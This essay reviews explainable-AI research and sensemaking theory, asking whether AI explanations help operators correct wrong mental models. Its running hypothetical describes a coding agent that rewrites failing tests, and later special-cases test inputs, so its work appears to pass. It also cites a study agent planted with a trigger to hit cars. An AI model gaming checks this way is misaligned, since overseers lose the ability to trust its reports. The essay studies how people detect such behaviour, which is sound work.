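Suppose Ruth has learned to check whether her agent has edited the tests. Then an update stops it from editing them, but now it sometimes adds a line to the program that gives the right answer only for the exact order used in the test. Ruth sees that the test files are unchanged and concludes that the repair is real. Her experience has made her less suspicious than a newcomer might be, because she has learned to look in the wrong place. Colleagues who learned from the same version may make the same mistake. Anyone who reads their old notes may also make it, unless the notes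 record which version they describe.

Some of what Ruth has learned would still be useful. She could place several different orders for €50 in a spare copy of the shop, which would expose the false repair without her guessing how the agent had produced it. *Why we need more showers in the aircraft* (Mohrmann, 2026) recommends a similar attitude for pilots, who should treat an unfamiliar situation as unclear until they recognise it and remember that their mental models depend on assumptions that may not hold. It is less clear how to teach this attitude. Mohrmann tried mindfulness training and found only tentative signs that it helped pilots in ambiguous situations.

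Varied practice might also help operators keep up with updates. After each update, a colleague could plant faults in a spare copy of the program and ask the operator to judge the agent's repairs, without saying which ones to distrust. But none of these experiments changed how the automation worked between practice and test, so we can't tell from them how much of an operator's training would still apply after an update.

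## How does supporting a frame differ from answering a why-question?

An operator whose training is out of date may still be able to ask the agent what it was doing. Researchers in *explainable AI*, which aims to make AI systems understandable to people, have worked mostly on answering the question "why did the system do that?" The data-frame theory suggests a different goal, which is to help the operator keep, repair or replace the frame that made the event surprising. One sentence can often answer the question and support the frame, but if it only answers the question, the operator can still be wrong about what the agent will do next, even though the answer is true.

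### Questions with a foil

A *why-question* asks for an explanation of one action or outcome, and it often implies a contrast with an alternative the asker expected, called the *foil*. Suppose an agent books a traveller on a 6 a.m. flight, and the traveller asks why. If the traveller expected the 9 a.m. flight, the answer may be that the later flight cost €200 more. If the traveller expected a train, the answer may be that no train arrives before the meeting. Many things helped to cause the booking, including the traveller's job, and the foil determines which few are worth mentioning.

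Philosophers and psychologists had studied why-questions for decades before the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed their work for AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws on the same research to describe good explanations as contrastive, selective and causal. According to Lombrozo, in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, children and adults favour simple explanations that cover a lot, especially when they have no direct evidence of what is probable.

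The foil can be hard for a machine to guess. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) imagine a household robot that helps bake a birthday cake and then puts it on the patio table. The robot's owner asks why the cake is outside. "It needs to be kept cool" is true, but the owner already knows that and expected to find the cake in the fridge. The useful answer is that it didn't fit there. Another person would probably guess at once that the owner was thinking of the fridge, but a robot that could have put the cake in several places has to work out which one the owner had in mind.

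### The frame behind the question

On the sensemaking view, the cake surprises the owner because their frame led them to look in the fridge. An answer is useful if it confirms that frame, repairs it or gives the owner a reason to replace it. Here a small repair is enough, because the owner was right about how the robot stores food and lacked only one fact about the size of the cake.

Other surprises call for more. Klein and colleagues describe one in their paper on the plausibility transition model, which they apply to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. The safeguards that normally prevent this aircraft from stalling also stopped working, but the pilot at the controls apparently believed it could not stall and kept climbing. A stall warning sounded, then went quiet because the aircraft had become too slow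 for the warning to operate. When the other pilot correctly lowered the nose, the aircraft sped up and the warning came back.

Suppose one of the pilots had asked at that moment why the stall warning was sounding. "Because the airspeed has risen above the warning's minimum" would have been true. It names a single cause and explains why the warning was sounding then and not a few seconds earlier. But it would have made lowering the nose look even more like a mistake, and it would not have corrected the pilots' beliefs that the aircraft could not stall and that the warning's silence was a sign of safety.

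The two views don't belong to separate camps, since Miller and Gary Klein co-wrote *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023) with Hoffman and others. The paper argues that all explanation involves *self-explanation*, meaning that people work out their own understanding from what they hear and see rather than simply taking in the explainer's. It lists 14 questions that can prompt someone to want an explanation of an AI system, and only one starts with "why" ("Why didn't it do z?"). Others are about what the system will do next, what it can't do, and what to do when it gets something wrong. The list doesn't show how often people ask each question, so why-questions may still be the most common. But an operator may ask "why?" to find out what happens next.

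Hoffman and colleagues also point out that a contrast may help only people who already know how the system normally behaves. Someone who has never used a booking agent may find the six o'clock flight puzzling without having a particular alternative in mind. That person needs an initial frame before a foil can help.

### Explaining an event and explaining a machine

A *local explanation* accounts for one action or output of a system, and a *global explanation* describes how the system works in general. In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) studied how people give both kinds. They examined 73 cases of explaining, including the 23 behind the plausibility transition model, with a particular interest in complex systems and technologies. They produced one model of global explaining and one of local explaining, in which a device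 has acted in a surprising way and someone wants to know why.

It makes sense to model surprised people and beginners separately, because a surprised person already has a frame, which has just failed, whereas a beginner may have none. Klein and colleagues argue that in either case the explainer has to do more than offer a statement. The explainer also has to consider what the learner knows and find out whether the learner is satisfied.

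The evidence supports some of these claims better than others. The researchers took their cases from books, magazines, newspapers and social media. These cases can show how people put an explanation together, but they are a poor guide to how explainers respond when a listener looks confused, because someone writing for a magazine can't see the readers.

Local and global explanations also overlapped. Hoffman and colleagues report that many global explanations in the corpus included particular instances, and that local ones often included a generalisation. For example, "I booked the early flight because I always choose the cheapest" explains one booking by giving a rule that covers all of them.

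The difference between answering a why-question and supporting a frame is separate from the difference between local and global explanations. A lecture on how language models predict text is a global explanation, but it would not tell Ruth, the programmer whose coding agent rewrote a test, whether the agent will do it again. A single local fact, the list of changed files, was enough to upset her frame.

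Mueller (2020), in *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more relevant distinction. People can tune a mental model gradually in response to feedback, or they can build or reorganise one and test hypotheses about it. "The cake didn't fit" is a matter of tuning, while the pilots of flight 447 needed to rebuild their mental model.

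The two kinds of explanation may also affect people differently. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) summarises research by Lamia Alam on a simulated diagnosis system. Local justifications made people more satisfied with decisions at the time, while global explanations affected how well they felt they understood the system at the end. Both results concern people's impressions, and Mueller and colleagues warn that extra explanation can make people trust a system more without understanding it better.

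### Three answers to the same surprise

Ruth's case illustrates these differences. Suppose that as soon as she sees the edited test, she asks the agent why it made the change. She could get any of three true responses.

The first is narrow: "The test expected free delivery, but the program charged €4.95, so I updated the test." The second exposes the assumption that misled her: "I counted the job as finished once every test passed. I didn't check whether the test or the program was right." The third gives her evidence instead of a reason. It shows her which files the agent opened, which don't include the shop's terms, and that when the program charged €30 for two €10 items, the agent changed that test too.

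| What Ruth wants to predict | After the narrow answer | After the answer about the assumption | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the agent edit the next test that fails? | Perhaps, but it may have thought that only this test was out of date | It may well do so | It may well do so, even when the test is plainly right |
| Would it help to show the agent the shop's terms? | It might | Probably not, if the agent doesn't check which file is right | Probably not, since no terms could make €30 the right price |
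| Are the earlier repairs real? | She has no particular reason to doubt them | She should check them | She should check them |

Ruth learns little from the narrow answer except that the edit was deliberate. The answer fits both of her rival frames, one in which the agent judged the test outdated and one in which it does whatever makes tests pass. If the agent misjudged the shop's rules, she should give it the rules, but if it will change any test that fails, she should stop it from editing tests. If the answer satisfies her, she might just give the agent the rules and believe she had solved the problem.

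The second answer tells her the most for its length because it corrects the assumption she had based everything else on, that "every test passes" means the program works. But she has to take the agent's word for it. An agent can be wrong about its own behaviour, and a confident but mistaken confession could lead an operator to abandon a sound frame.

The evidence doesn't depend on the agent's description of itself. But to think of the €30 trial, someone had to know which two frames to tell apart. Ruth would do best to hear the second answer and then run the trial, since the answer gives her something to test.

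### Answering the belief behind the question

The narrow answer fails because it doesn't address what Ruth believed when she asked. An explainer who could infer her belief from the question might do better. Chandra and colleagues have built a mathematical model of how a person could make that inference.

In their model, Alice explains and Bob asks. Bob has a picture of the world, *m*, that is wrong in some respect. When something happens that would be very unlikely if *m* were true, he will probably ask why. Alice can't see *m*, so she works backwards from what Bob has asked about and what he has let pass:

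P(*m* | Bob's behaviour) ∝ P(*m*) × P(Bob is silent about earlier events | *m*) × P(Bob asks about this event | *m*)

P(*m*) is how likely Alice thought each picture was before he asked, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Alice then considers the things she could say. Each possible statement, *u*, has a value, which she averages over the pictures Bob might have:

V(*u*) = p(this event | *m* after *u*) + γ × p(the next event | *m* after *u*) + γ² × p(the one after that | *m* after *u*) + …

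A statement therefore scores well if it would make both the present event and later ones unsurprising to Bob. The number γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much the later events count. Alice subtracts a penalty for the statement's length and a "social cost" for telling Bob things he already knows, which can sound condescending. The better a statement scores, the more likely she is to choose it.

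Chandra and colleagues compared this model with the choices of 100 people, five of whom they excluded for failing comprehension checks. In the story, Alice is taking Bob to buy a snack, and her route may depend on four facts: whether a parade is blocking Main Street, whether she needs cash, whether one of the shops is closed and whether the bank workers are on strike. Bob asks why they are going this way, and participants chose which of the facts Alice should mention. Across 15 versions of the story, the model accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in how often people chose each fact.

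In one version, Alice makes a turn because she needs cash and the bank is shut, and Bob asks her about it. People had Alice give this reason, but they also had her mention that Main Street was closed, because Bob would otherwise be surprised again on the way back. Mentioning the closure goes beyond Bob's question and prepares him for the next event, as someone who wanted to support his frame would do.

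The researchers then removed parts of the model one at a time and fitted each reduced version to the same data.

| Version of the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 88% |
| Alice doesn't infer what Bob believes | 86% |
| Alice ignores Bob's future confusion | 81% |
| Alice pays no social cost for telling Bob what he knows | 51% |

The inference about Bob's beliefs most resembles finding out someone's frame, but it made the least difference. Without it, Alice assumes that Bob knows of nothing unusual, which is usually a good guess in this town. The inference did matter in some versions. In one, Bob had let an earlier turn pass without comment, which suggested that he already knew one shop was closed, and people preferred that Alice tell him something else. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that people avoid stating the obvious than that they diagnose each other's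 mistakes. It also measured what people thought Alice should say, not whether a confused Bob would have understood.

Two of the model's simplifications matter for operators. Bob believes whatever Alice tells him and corrects his picture, so he never uses a knowledge shield to explain away what she says. His picture can also be wrong only about the four facts, which give 16 possible combinations, so the model excludes a Bob who thinks they are walking to the cinema. Chandra and colleagues themselves mention another gap, that someone can have all the facts and still not have worked out what follows from them. A chess player who sees an opponent give up a queen knows the rules and the position, but may not have looked far enough ahead to see the checkmate.

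The same researchers have used the method in a tool for programmers. In JavaScript, adding two empty lists produces empty text, which surprises even experts. When a programmer asks why, the tool looks for a common misconception that would have led them to expect something else. It then corrects the misconception by explaining that the plus sign turns anything that isn't a number into text, and that an empty list becomes empty text. That answer also lets the programmer predict what will happen with other lists. A similar tool for coding agents might include "the agent treats tests as correct" in its list of misconceptions. It would need a new list whenever an update changed how the agent behaved.

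Spillner and colleagues propose something similar for robots and other agents that deal with the same person for months or years. They call explanations of a system's inner workings *introspective*, and contrast them with *extrospective* explanations, which also take account of what the user expects. If the robot's decision about the cake surprised its owner, its reasoning should include a fact or rule that the owner doesn't share, which they call the *uncommon ground*. The owner may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or may not have noticed how cool it is outside. Or the owner may know both but think that a cake shouldn't be left on a patio.

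To guess which fact the owner is missing, the robot would keep a record of the situation, the user, their past exchanges and its general rules. If the owner had mentioned the cold an hour earlier, the robot could rule that out and mention the fridge instead. The robot would look for whatever was most likely to be news to the owner, so it would not need to know the foil. The patio case also shows that sometimes the robot's frame needs repair. If the owner objects to cakes on patios, the robot should change its rule.

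The proposal works most naturally for a robot that reasons with explicit facts and rules, because the robot can compare each of them with what the owner probably believes. Spillner and colleagues think it could extend to machine learning, but a neural network doesn't come with a list of facts and rules to compare. Even a rule-based robot can search all its facts and rules without finding the source of a disagreement, for example when the owner is worried about the neighbour's dog and the robot has never detected a dog.

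### In defence of why-questions

Defenders of the why-question view can point out that both of these proposals begin with a why-question and end by correcting a belief. This is possible because the foil reveals the frame. If Ruth asks why the agent changed the test *rather than the program*, she shows that she regards the test as the standard and expects the program to be repaired. A good contrastive answer would be that the agent had no instruction to treat the test as correct, which is very close to the answer that exposes her assumption. On this argument, the narrow answer was a bad answer to her question. That seems right, provided the explainer finds the right foil. Ruth might equally have meant "rather than asking me first", in which case she would need to know when the agent asks for permission.

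People can also ask follow-up questions. After the narrow answer, Ruth could ask why the agent hadn't changed the program, and then whether it had checked which of them was right. Including her first question, three short questions would lead her to the mistaken assumption. Even a question based on a wrong frame can reveal the fact that shows the frame is wrong. In Kosovo, the students mentioned their mothers only after interviewers asked why they felt unsafe, which assumed that the students were the ones deciding. But people have to want to ask again. In experiments by Foster and Keane, students who wrote down an explanation for an odd event found it less surprising than students who only answered simple questions about the story. If an answer from a machine has the same effect, Ruth may stop asking once she gets a plausible one.

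Limited time is another reason to keep answers short. The captain who pressed the go-around button by mistake needed the first officer to name the button, not explain how the automation worked. On flight 447, "we have stalled" might have helped more than any description of the warning system. But these examples don't favour one view over the other, because in each of them a few words supply a new frame, which a longer answer may fail to do.

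The objection that proponents of sensemaking should find hardest to answer is that supporting a frame gives the asker less control than answering a question does. Someone who answers the question lets the asker decide what to do with the answer, while someone who sets out to repair the asker's frame has already decided that it is faulty, and may be wrong. It is also easier to check whether an answer names a real cause than whether a person's frame has improved. Unless designers say what the operator should be able to predict or do afterwards, "supporting sensemaking" could describe almost any display.

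### Where the views conflict

| | Answering a why-question | Supporting a frame |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A surprise that the operator has noticed | A surprise, a gap in the operator's knowledge, or data the operator has missed |
| Unit of explanation | One event and its foil | The frame and the events it should predict |
| Who must ask | The operator | The operator, a colleague or nobody |
| What counts as success | The operator learns what made the difference and is satisfied | The operator predicts better and acts well |
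| Time needed | Usually a sentence or two | Anything from a few words to a series of trials |
| Typical failure | A true answer leaves a wrong frame in place | The operator gets too much information, or a push towards a worse frame |

Much of the time, supporting an operator's frame only requires answering a why-question. When the frame is sound but has a gap, one well-chosen cause fills it, and the data-frame theory gives no reason to say more. For example, a traveller who asks why an agent booked the earlier flight may only need to know that the later one cost €200 more.

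The two views conflict when operators have no question to ask. The crew whose autopilot disconnected during a go-around saw the nose rise as they expected, so they had no reason to ask why. A system that answers why-questions would have told them nothing, however good its answers were. To support their frame, a system would have had to provide information before they asked, which would sometimes mean interrupting crews who had everything under control.

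Supporting a frame and answering a why-question also differ in what they can leave out. An answer to a why-question selects a few causes and drops whatever didn't help produce the event, but the operator may need some of that information to doubt the frame. When the first officer saw the fuel imbalance warning, a true answer to "why did this come on?" was that the two tanks differed by 600 kg. That answer doesn't need to mention that one tank was as full as at take-off, but this was the best clue that the fuel wasn't leaking.

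The disagreement about when to stop is less clear than the table suggests. Klein and colleagues also treat the learner's satisfaction as part of explaining, and in their later model people stop once a story seems plausible enough. Both views therefore describe people as stopping at much the same point, but they lead to different advice for the agent's designer. A designer who aims for satisfaction can ask Ruth whether the answer was helpful, while one who aims for a better frame has to ask her what the agent will do with the next failing test, then run the test to check her prediction.

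## Do AI explanations help people give up a wrong frame?

AI explanations sometimes help people give up a wrong frame, but not reliably. In most experiments, explanations make people agree with an AI more often but do little to help them reject its mistakes. Explanations have helped most when people already knew something had gone wrong, or could check the explanation against something they could see. Very few researchers have followed anyone from a wrong frame to a better one, so much of the evidence is indirect.

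An explanation could help at four points. Suppose Ruth's coding agent rewrote a test. An explanation could help her notice the edit, doubt that the agent repairs programs, work out that it does whatever makes tests pass, or act on this by checking its earlier repairs. Most experiments cover only one or two of these points.

Whether a persuasive explanation helps also depends on who is wrong. If a doctor has the wrong diagnosis and the AI has the right one, the explanation helps just by getting the doctor to agree. If the AI is wrong, persuading the doctor does harm.

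### When the AI is wrong

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Later findings have mostly been consistent with this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

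Their own experiment shows how explanations can raise scores without helping anyone spot an error. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI judged each price and was right about three cars in four. Half the participants also saw the AI's reasons. Separately, half saw the AI's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
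|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Reasons | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall opinion only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Photo and specification opinions as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

The AI's reasons raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, because participants agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. Agreeing every time would have made them correct on about 75 per cent of the cars, but even the group with the most information was correct on only 67 per cent.

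The AI gave one opinion based on a car's photo and another based on its specifications. These sometimes conflicted, which looks like an anomaly. Seeing the conflict didn't change people's decisions, but seeing the two opinions agree made people follow the AI more. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its opinions agreed or conflicted. Participants therefore lost nothing by ignoring the conflict, but they were wrong to take agreement as a sign that the AI was right.

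The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which the anomaly was more informative. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when an explanation came with them. The difference could be due to chance, although a benefit of up to seven points is also consistent with the data.

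These explanations highlighted what the AI had relied on in the X-ray, including irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80. Users could therefore see evidence against the AI, but a highlighted bone is an anomaly only to someone who expects the AI to use other parts of the X-ray and takes the highlight as a reason to doubt it. Users made little of the highlights, just as Joe, the student pilot, made little of the runways he flew over that pointed the wrong way.

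More persuasive explanations may make a wrong frame harder to give up. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions shown with explanations written by a language model. People relied on the AI more when it gave an explanation, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy hardly changed. The researchers made this comparison after the main analysis, so it needs repeating.

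### When the person is wrong

Explanations help a little more when the AI is right and the person is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, laypeople read radiology reports. When the initial framing was wrong and the AI was right, people who saw an explanation reached the correct answer 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for those who saw only the AI's prediction.

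This is indirect evidence of reframing, because the researchers identified the wrong framings from a control group's answers and didn't track whether individuals gave up frames they held. Anyone who simply deferred to the AI would also have counted as a success.

*Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* covers 359 diagnoses that physicians initially got wrong and the AI got right. With the AI's advice alone, physicians corrected 189 of them. With explanations as well, they corrected 199. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5 per cent, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance.

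An AI's disagreement is itself an anomaly for the person to explain. These results suggest that most of the help in giving up a wrong frame comes from learning that the AI disagrees, and that explanations add little, at least when they are highlighted areas of an image.

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, came closer to observing a frame change, because they recorded people's beliefs before and after the task. They asked 153 property experts how much various features, such as a balcony, add to the price of a German apartment. The experts then priced apartments with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions plus an explanation that listed how many euros each feature added or subtracted. Afterwards, the experts stated their beliefs again.

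Experts who saw explanations shifted their beliefs about the features roughly a quarter of the way towards those explanations, while experts who saw only predictions barely changed theirs. Explanations can therefore change how people understand something.

But the experts learned selectively. Their beliefs followed an explanation about 50 per cent more closely if it agreed with them about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. Agreement made no reliable difference to beliefs they held with low confidence, but for those they held with high confidence, an explanation that agreed had about three times the effect of one that disagreed. Explanations thus helped confident people least, which is a problem if they are wrong. The experts weren't necessarily being unreasonable, since someone with good reason to be confident may take a contrary explanation as a sign that the AI is mistaken.

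The new beliefs were not clearly better, either. The explanations, which came from Frankfurt and Cologne, linked a high share of Green voters in a district to higher prices. Experts who had seen them later applied this link in Chemnitz, a very different market. They cut their estimates for a district with few Green voters by more than a third compared with the other experts, and their estimates were no more accurate. In a companion experiment, 607 laypeople played an investment game. Explanations changed how they thought and led them to play worse, so that those who saw explanations earned 8.9 per cent less than those who saw only predictions.

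### Finding out why an agent failed

These AI systems only gave advice. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of an agent that acts. Seventy people watched videos of a game character failing to make coffee from ingredients such as lava. The researchers had altered the game world, for example by moving or hiding an object, and participants had to identify the change.

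Everyone saw the video and four snapshots from it. For 37 of the 70 people, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see in order to act correctly. This group found the cause 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the others, and took no longer to do so.

| What the researchers did | Found the cause with the explanation | Found it without |
|---|---|---|
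| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |

This is by far the largest benefit in any of these experiments, and it concerns the third of the four points, finding a better account. Participants knew from the start that the agent had failed, so they didn't have to notice the failure or doubt the agent. They chose the cause from short lists that included the right answer, and the researchers made sure one of the snapshots showed the moment the agent went wrong.

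The explanation may also have made the puzzle easier in a way that wouldn't carry over to other failures. Singh and colleagues had trained the agents in a world that never changed, so an image of what an agent expected would largely have shown the world before the tampering. Participants could find the change by comparing the two pictures. Nobody had tampered with the world of Ruth's agent, and a picture of its expectations would not have shown her that it treats a rewritten test as a repair.

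The study tested only diagnosis. Singh and colleagues hope that people could use such explanations to rearrange an agent's surroundings so that it behaves better, but they didn't test this. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) measured performance when people were told which goals an AI teammate had inferred. These people thought the collaboration was better, but they didn't perform any better.

### Explanations that give errors away

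An explanation can also help by being visibly wrong. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) showed people simulated drives in an autonomous car that explained its actions. Participants saw three versions of each scenario, with identical driving but different explanations, as *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes. When the explanations contained errors, people rated the car's driving lower and were less willing to rely on it.

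Here an explanation did make people doubt the agent. Unlike the clinicians, they could compare the explanation with something they understood, since anyone can see whether there is a cyclist in the road. Their doubt was reasonable but not necessarily correct, because a car that misdescribes the road may have misperceived it, or may drive well and have a faulty explanation system. The researchers also acknowledge that people's survey answers may differ from what they would do in a real car.

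Research on language models supports the same conclusion. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that inconsistencies in an explanation reduced reliance on wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) summarise that result in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, and tried deliberately supplying contrary evidence. They gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of about 25 people. Each person judged eight answers and earned money for correct judgments.

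| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade people without informing them, and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helps people tell whether it is right. Their results don't fully support this. People who saw the written reasoning accepted right answers far more often than people who saw no explanation, and accepted wrong answers no more often. They also made as many correct judgments overall as people who saw arguments for and against.

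Two-sided arguments did better than no explanation, 47 per cent against 54, but the difference is only about seven wrong answers out of a hundred and could easily be chance. The idea is still promising because it fits the theory. An argument against the answer gives people an anomaly and something to compare, which a one-sided argument does not. *Evaluative AI*, which presents evidence for and against several hypotheses instead of one recommendation, is based on a similar idea.

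### Can an explanation become a knowledge shield?

An explanation might supply evidence against a frame, but it can also supply an excuse for keeping one. If Ruth's agent fluently tells her that the test was out of date, she can use that explanation as a knowledge shield when she finds another edited test.

Several results fit this worry. The confident experts in Bauer's study paid the most attention to explanations that agreed with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people spent much less time on an AI's suggestion and explanation when the suggestion matched their first choice, so they had little chance of noticing a flaw in the reasoning. The persuasive explanations in the language-model study increased reliance mainly on wrong predictions.

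AI advice can also keep people from starting to look for another frame. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer a question or admit that they didn't know. With AI advice available, they almost stopped admitting it. The advice was usually wrong, yet they felt more confident. Paying them for accuracy helped somewhat, but they still said "I don't know" much less often than people without AI. Someone who has just rejected a frame needs to be able to admit not knowing, because that leaves room to look for another. However, these experiments tested advice rather than explanations, so they can't show that a good explanation would make the problem worse.

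It is reasonable to worry that people will use AI explanations as a knowledge shield, but none of these studies tested whether they do. To test this, researchers would have to give people an explanation, show them something that contradicts it, and record whether they use the explanation to dismiss the contradiction. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise calls it plausible that fluent language makes people defer to AI more, but found no study that tested this directly.

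### Identity, reflection and order

Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sensible AI* that explanations fail because researchers have concentrated on improving the explanation and neglected the person who receives it. They derive a claim about people and AI from each of the seven properties of sensemaking that Karl Weick described in organisations.

Kaur and colleagues claim that people faced with several explanations will adopt whichever supports a positive identity. In their hypothetical example, a social media site removes two users' posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Sharon is a conservative who opposes vaccination. The site tells her that its model considered the type of content, her earlier flagged posts, the topic and her predicted political affiliation. She seizes on the affiliation and looks no further. Avery, a doctor who wants to share all the facts, decides that the images must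 have been too graphic. Both users keep a good opinion of themselves without learning how the model works.

Another claim is that an explanation harms sensemaking if it arrives before the person has had time to reflect. In one example, a radiologist checks an AI that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The AI highlights parts of the lungs, but also spots near the edge of the image that depend only on how the X-ray was taken. A radiologist who first thought about what the AI should look at might notice the problem. One who sees the highlights immediately may instead attribute the odd spots to the patient coughing and moving, and not doubt the AI.

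Kaur and colleagues use Sharon, Avery and the radiologist as illustrations, not as evidence, and they tested none of the seven claims. Other researchers have since produced results relevant to some of those claims, though mostly without trying to test Weick's ideas.

The closest evidence on identity is that experts' beliefs moved more towards an explanation when it confirmed what they already believed. This shows a preference for existing beliefs, but not for flattering ones. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy being proved right, but they didn't measure that either.

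The evidence about reflection is mixed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a study of people who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. AI help improved their counts of these events about four times as much when it came as a final check as when it was available from the start. On another measure, seeing how the AI worked also made the most difference at the end. Yet participants preferred to have the help from the start. The performance results support the claim, although the timing applied to all the AI's help, not just its explanations.

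In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, however, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. The researchers think these people had become attached to their choice. But the study didn't assign thinking times, so people may also have taken longer when they had better reasons. Both results can be true, because reflection gives people their own frame to check the AI against, and that frame may be wrong.

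Kaur and colleagues also claim that the order in which people see explanations affects what they understand. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that people who see a system's strengths first later make significantly more errors. First impressions may also have contributed to the results of a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The AI was right about the first ten mammograms. When it was later wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when it was right. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Every radiologist saw the correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much the order mattered.

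### What would measure reframing?

Many researchers ask people whether an explanation was useful, which is easy but provides little information about their frame. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), people read about household robots that did something unexpected and rated how useful six possible explanations were. The subject is very close to automation surprise, but a high rating doesn't show whether anyone understood the robot better.

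Palod and colleagues' results show how misleading ratings of an explanation's helpfulness can be. When people found the model's written reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers, and 56 per cent of their judgments were correct, compared with 67 per cent when they found it unhelpful. When the explanation gave arguments for and against instead, people judged better if they found it helpful. Helpfulness ratings therefore can't be used to measure understanding without some other measure to interpret them.

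Agreement with the AI is no better as a measure, because it rises whenever people become more trusting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) recommends measuring whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This is an improvement, but it doesn't measure reframing. A buyer who rejects an AI's wrong price for a car because she dislikes the colour has relied on the AI appropriately, even though she has learned nothing about the AI.

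Better measures would look at what a person expects, what they look for and when they change their mind.

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the agent's next action | Whether the frame produces correct expectations | A wrong frame can predict the right action |
| Detecting a planted fault | Whether people notice an anomaly and find its cause | A warning that there is a fault does the noticing for them |
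| Hypotheses considered | Whether people seek and compare frames | A long list may leave out the true explanation |
| Time to drop a wrong account | How long people preserve a frame after contrary evidence | People may change their minds silently |

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking people to predict an agent's next action or name its goal. The explanation can't include the answer, and the case has to be one where rival frames lead to different answers, like Ruth's €30 trial. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) recommends also asking people for their confidence and reasons with each prediction, which would show when a correct guess rests on a wrong frame.

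Having people bet money can make their predictions more honest. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, sometimes unsuccessfully, and had them bet on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss. Bets measure how reliable people think the robot is, but not why they think so. The robot gave no explanations, though researchers could easily add them to a similar study.

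Studies with planted faults are rarer. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), researchers built a driving agent that began trying to hit other cars after a certain trigger, and asked 13 graduate students to find the trigger. The students knew what the fault was, so this tested diagnosis, as the coffee experiment did. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes an experiment, planned but not yet run, that would also test whether people notice a fault. People would build houses in Minecraft with an AI partner whose perception, decisions or actions sometimes went wrong at random, and the researchers would see whether people could tell why.

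The last two measures require a record of people's thoughts as they change. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) obtained such a record by having people think aloud while they played games with unknown rules. One player believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking its white end was enough, and took back the earlier explanation. From such a recording, researchers could count the explanations a player considered and time how long the player kept a wrong one after the first contrary evidence. One set of recordings also included 79 occasions when players said they didn't understand a rule and offered no explanation. Counting these occasions would be useful if AI advice discourages people from admitting that they don't understand.

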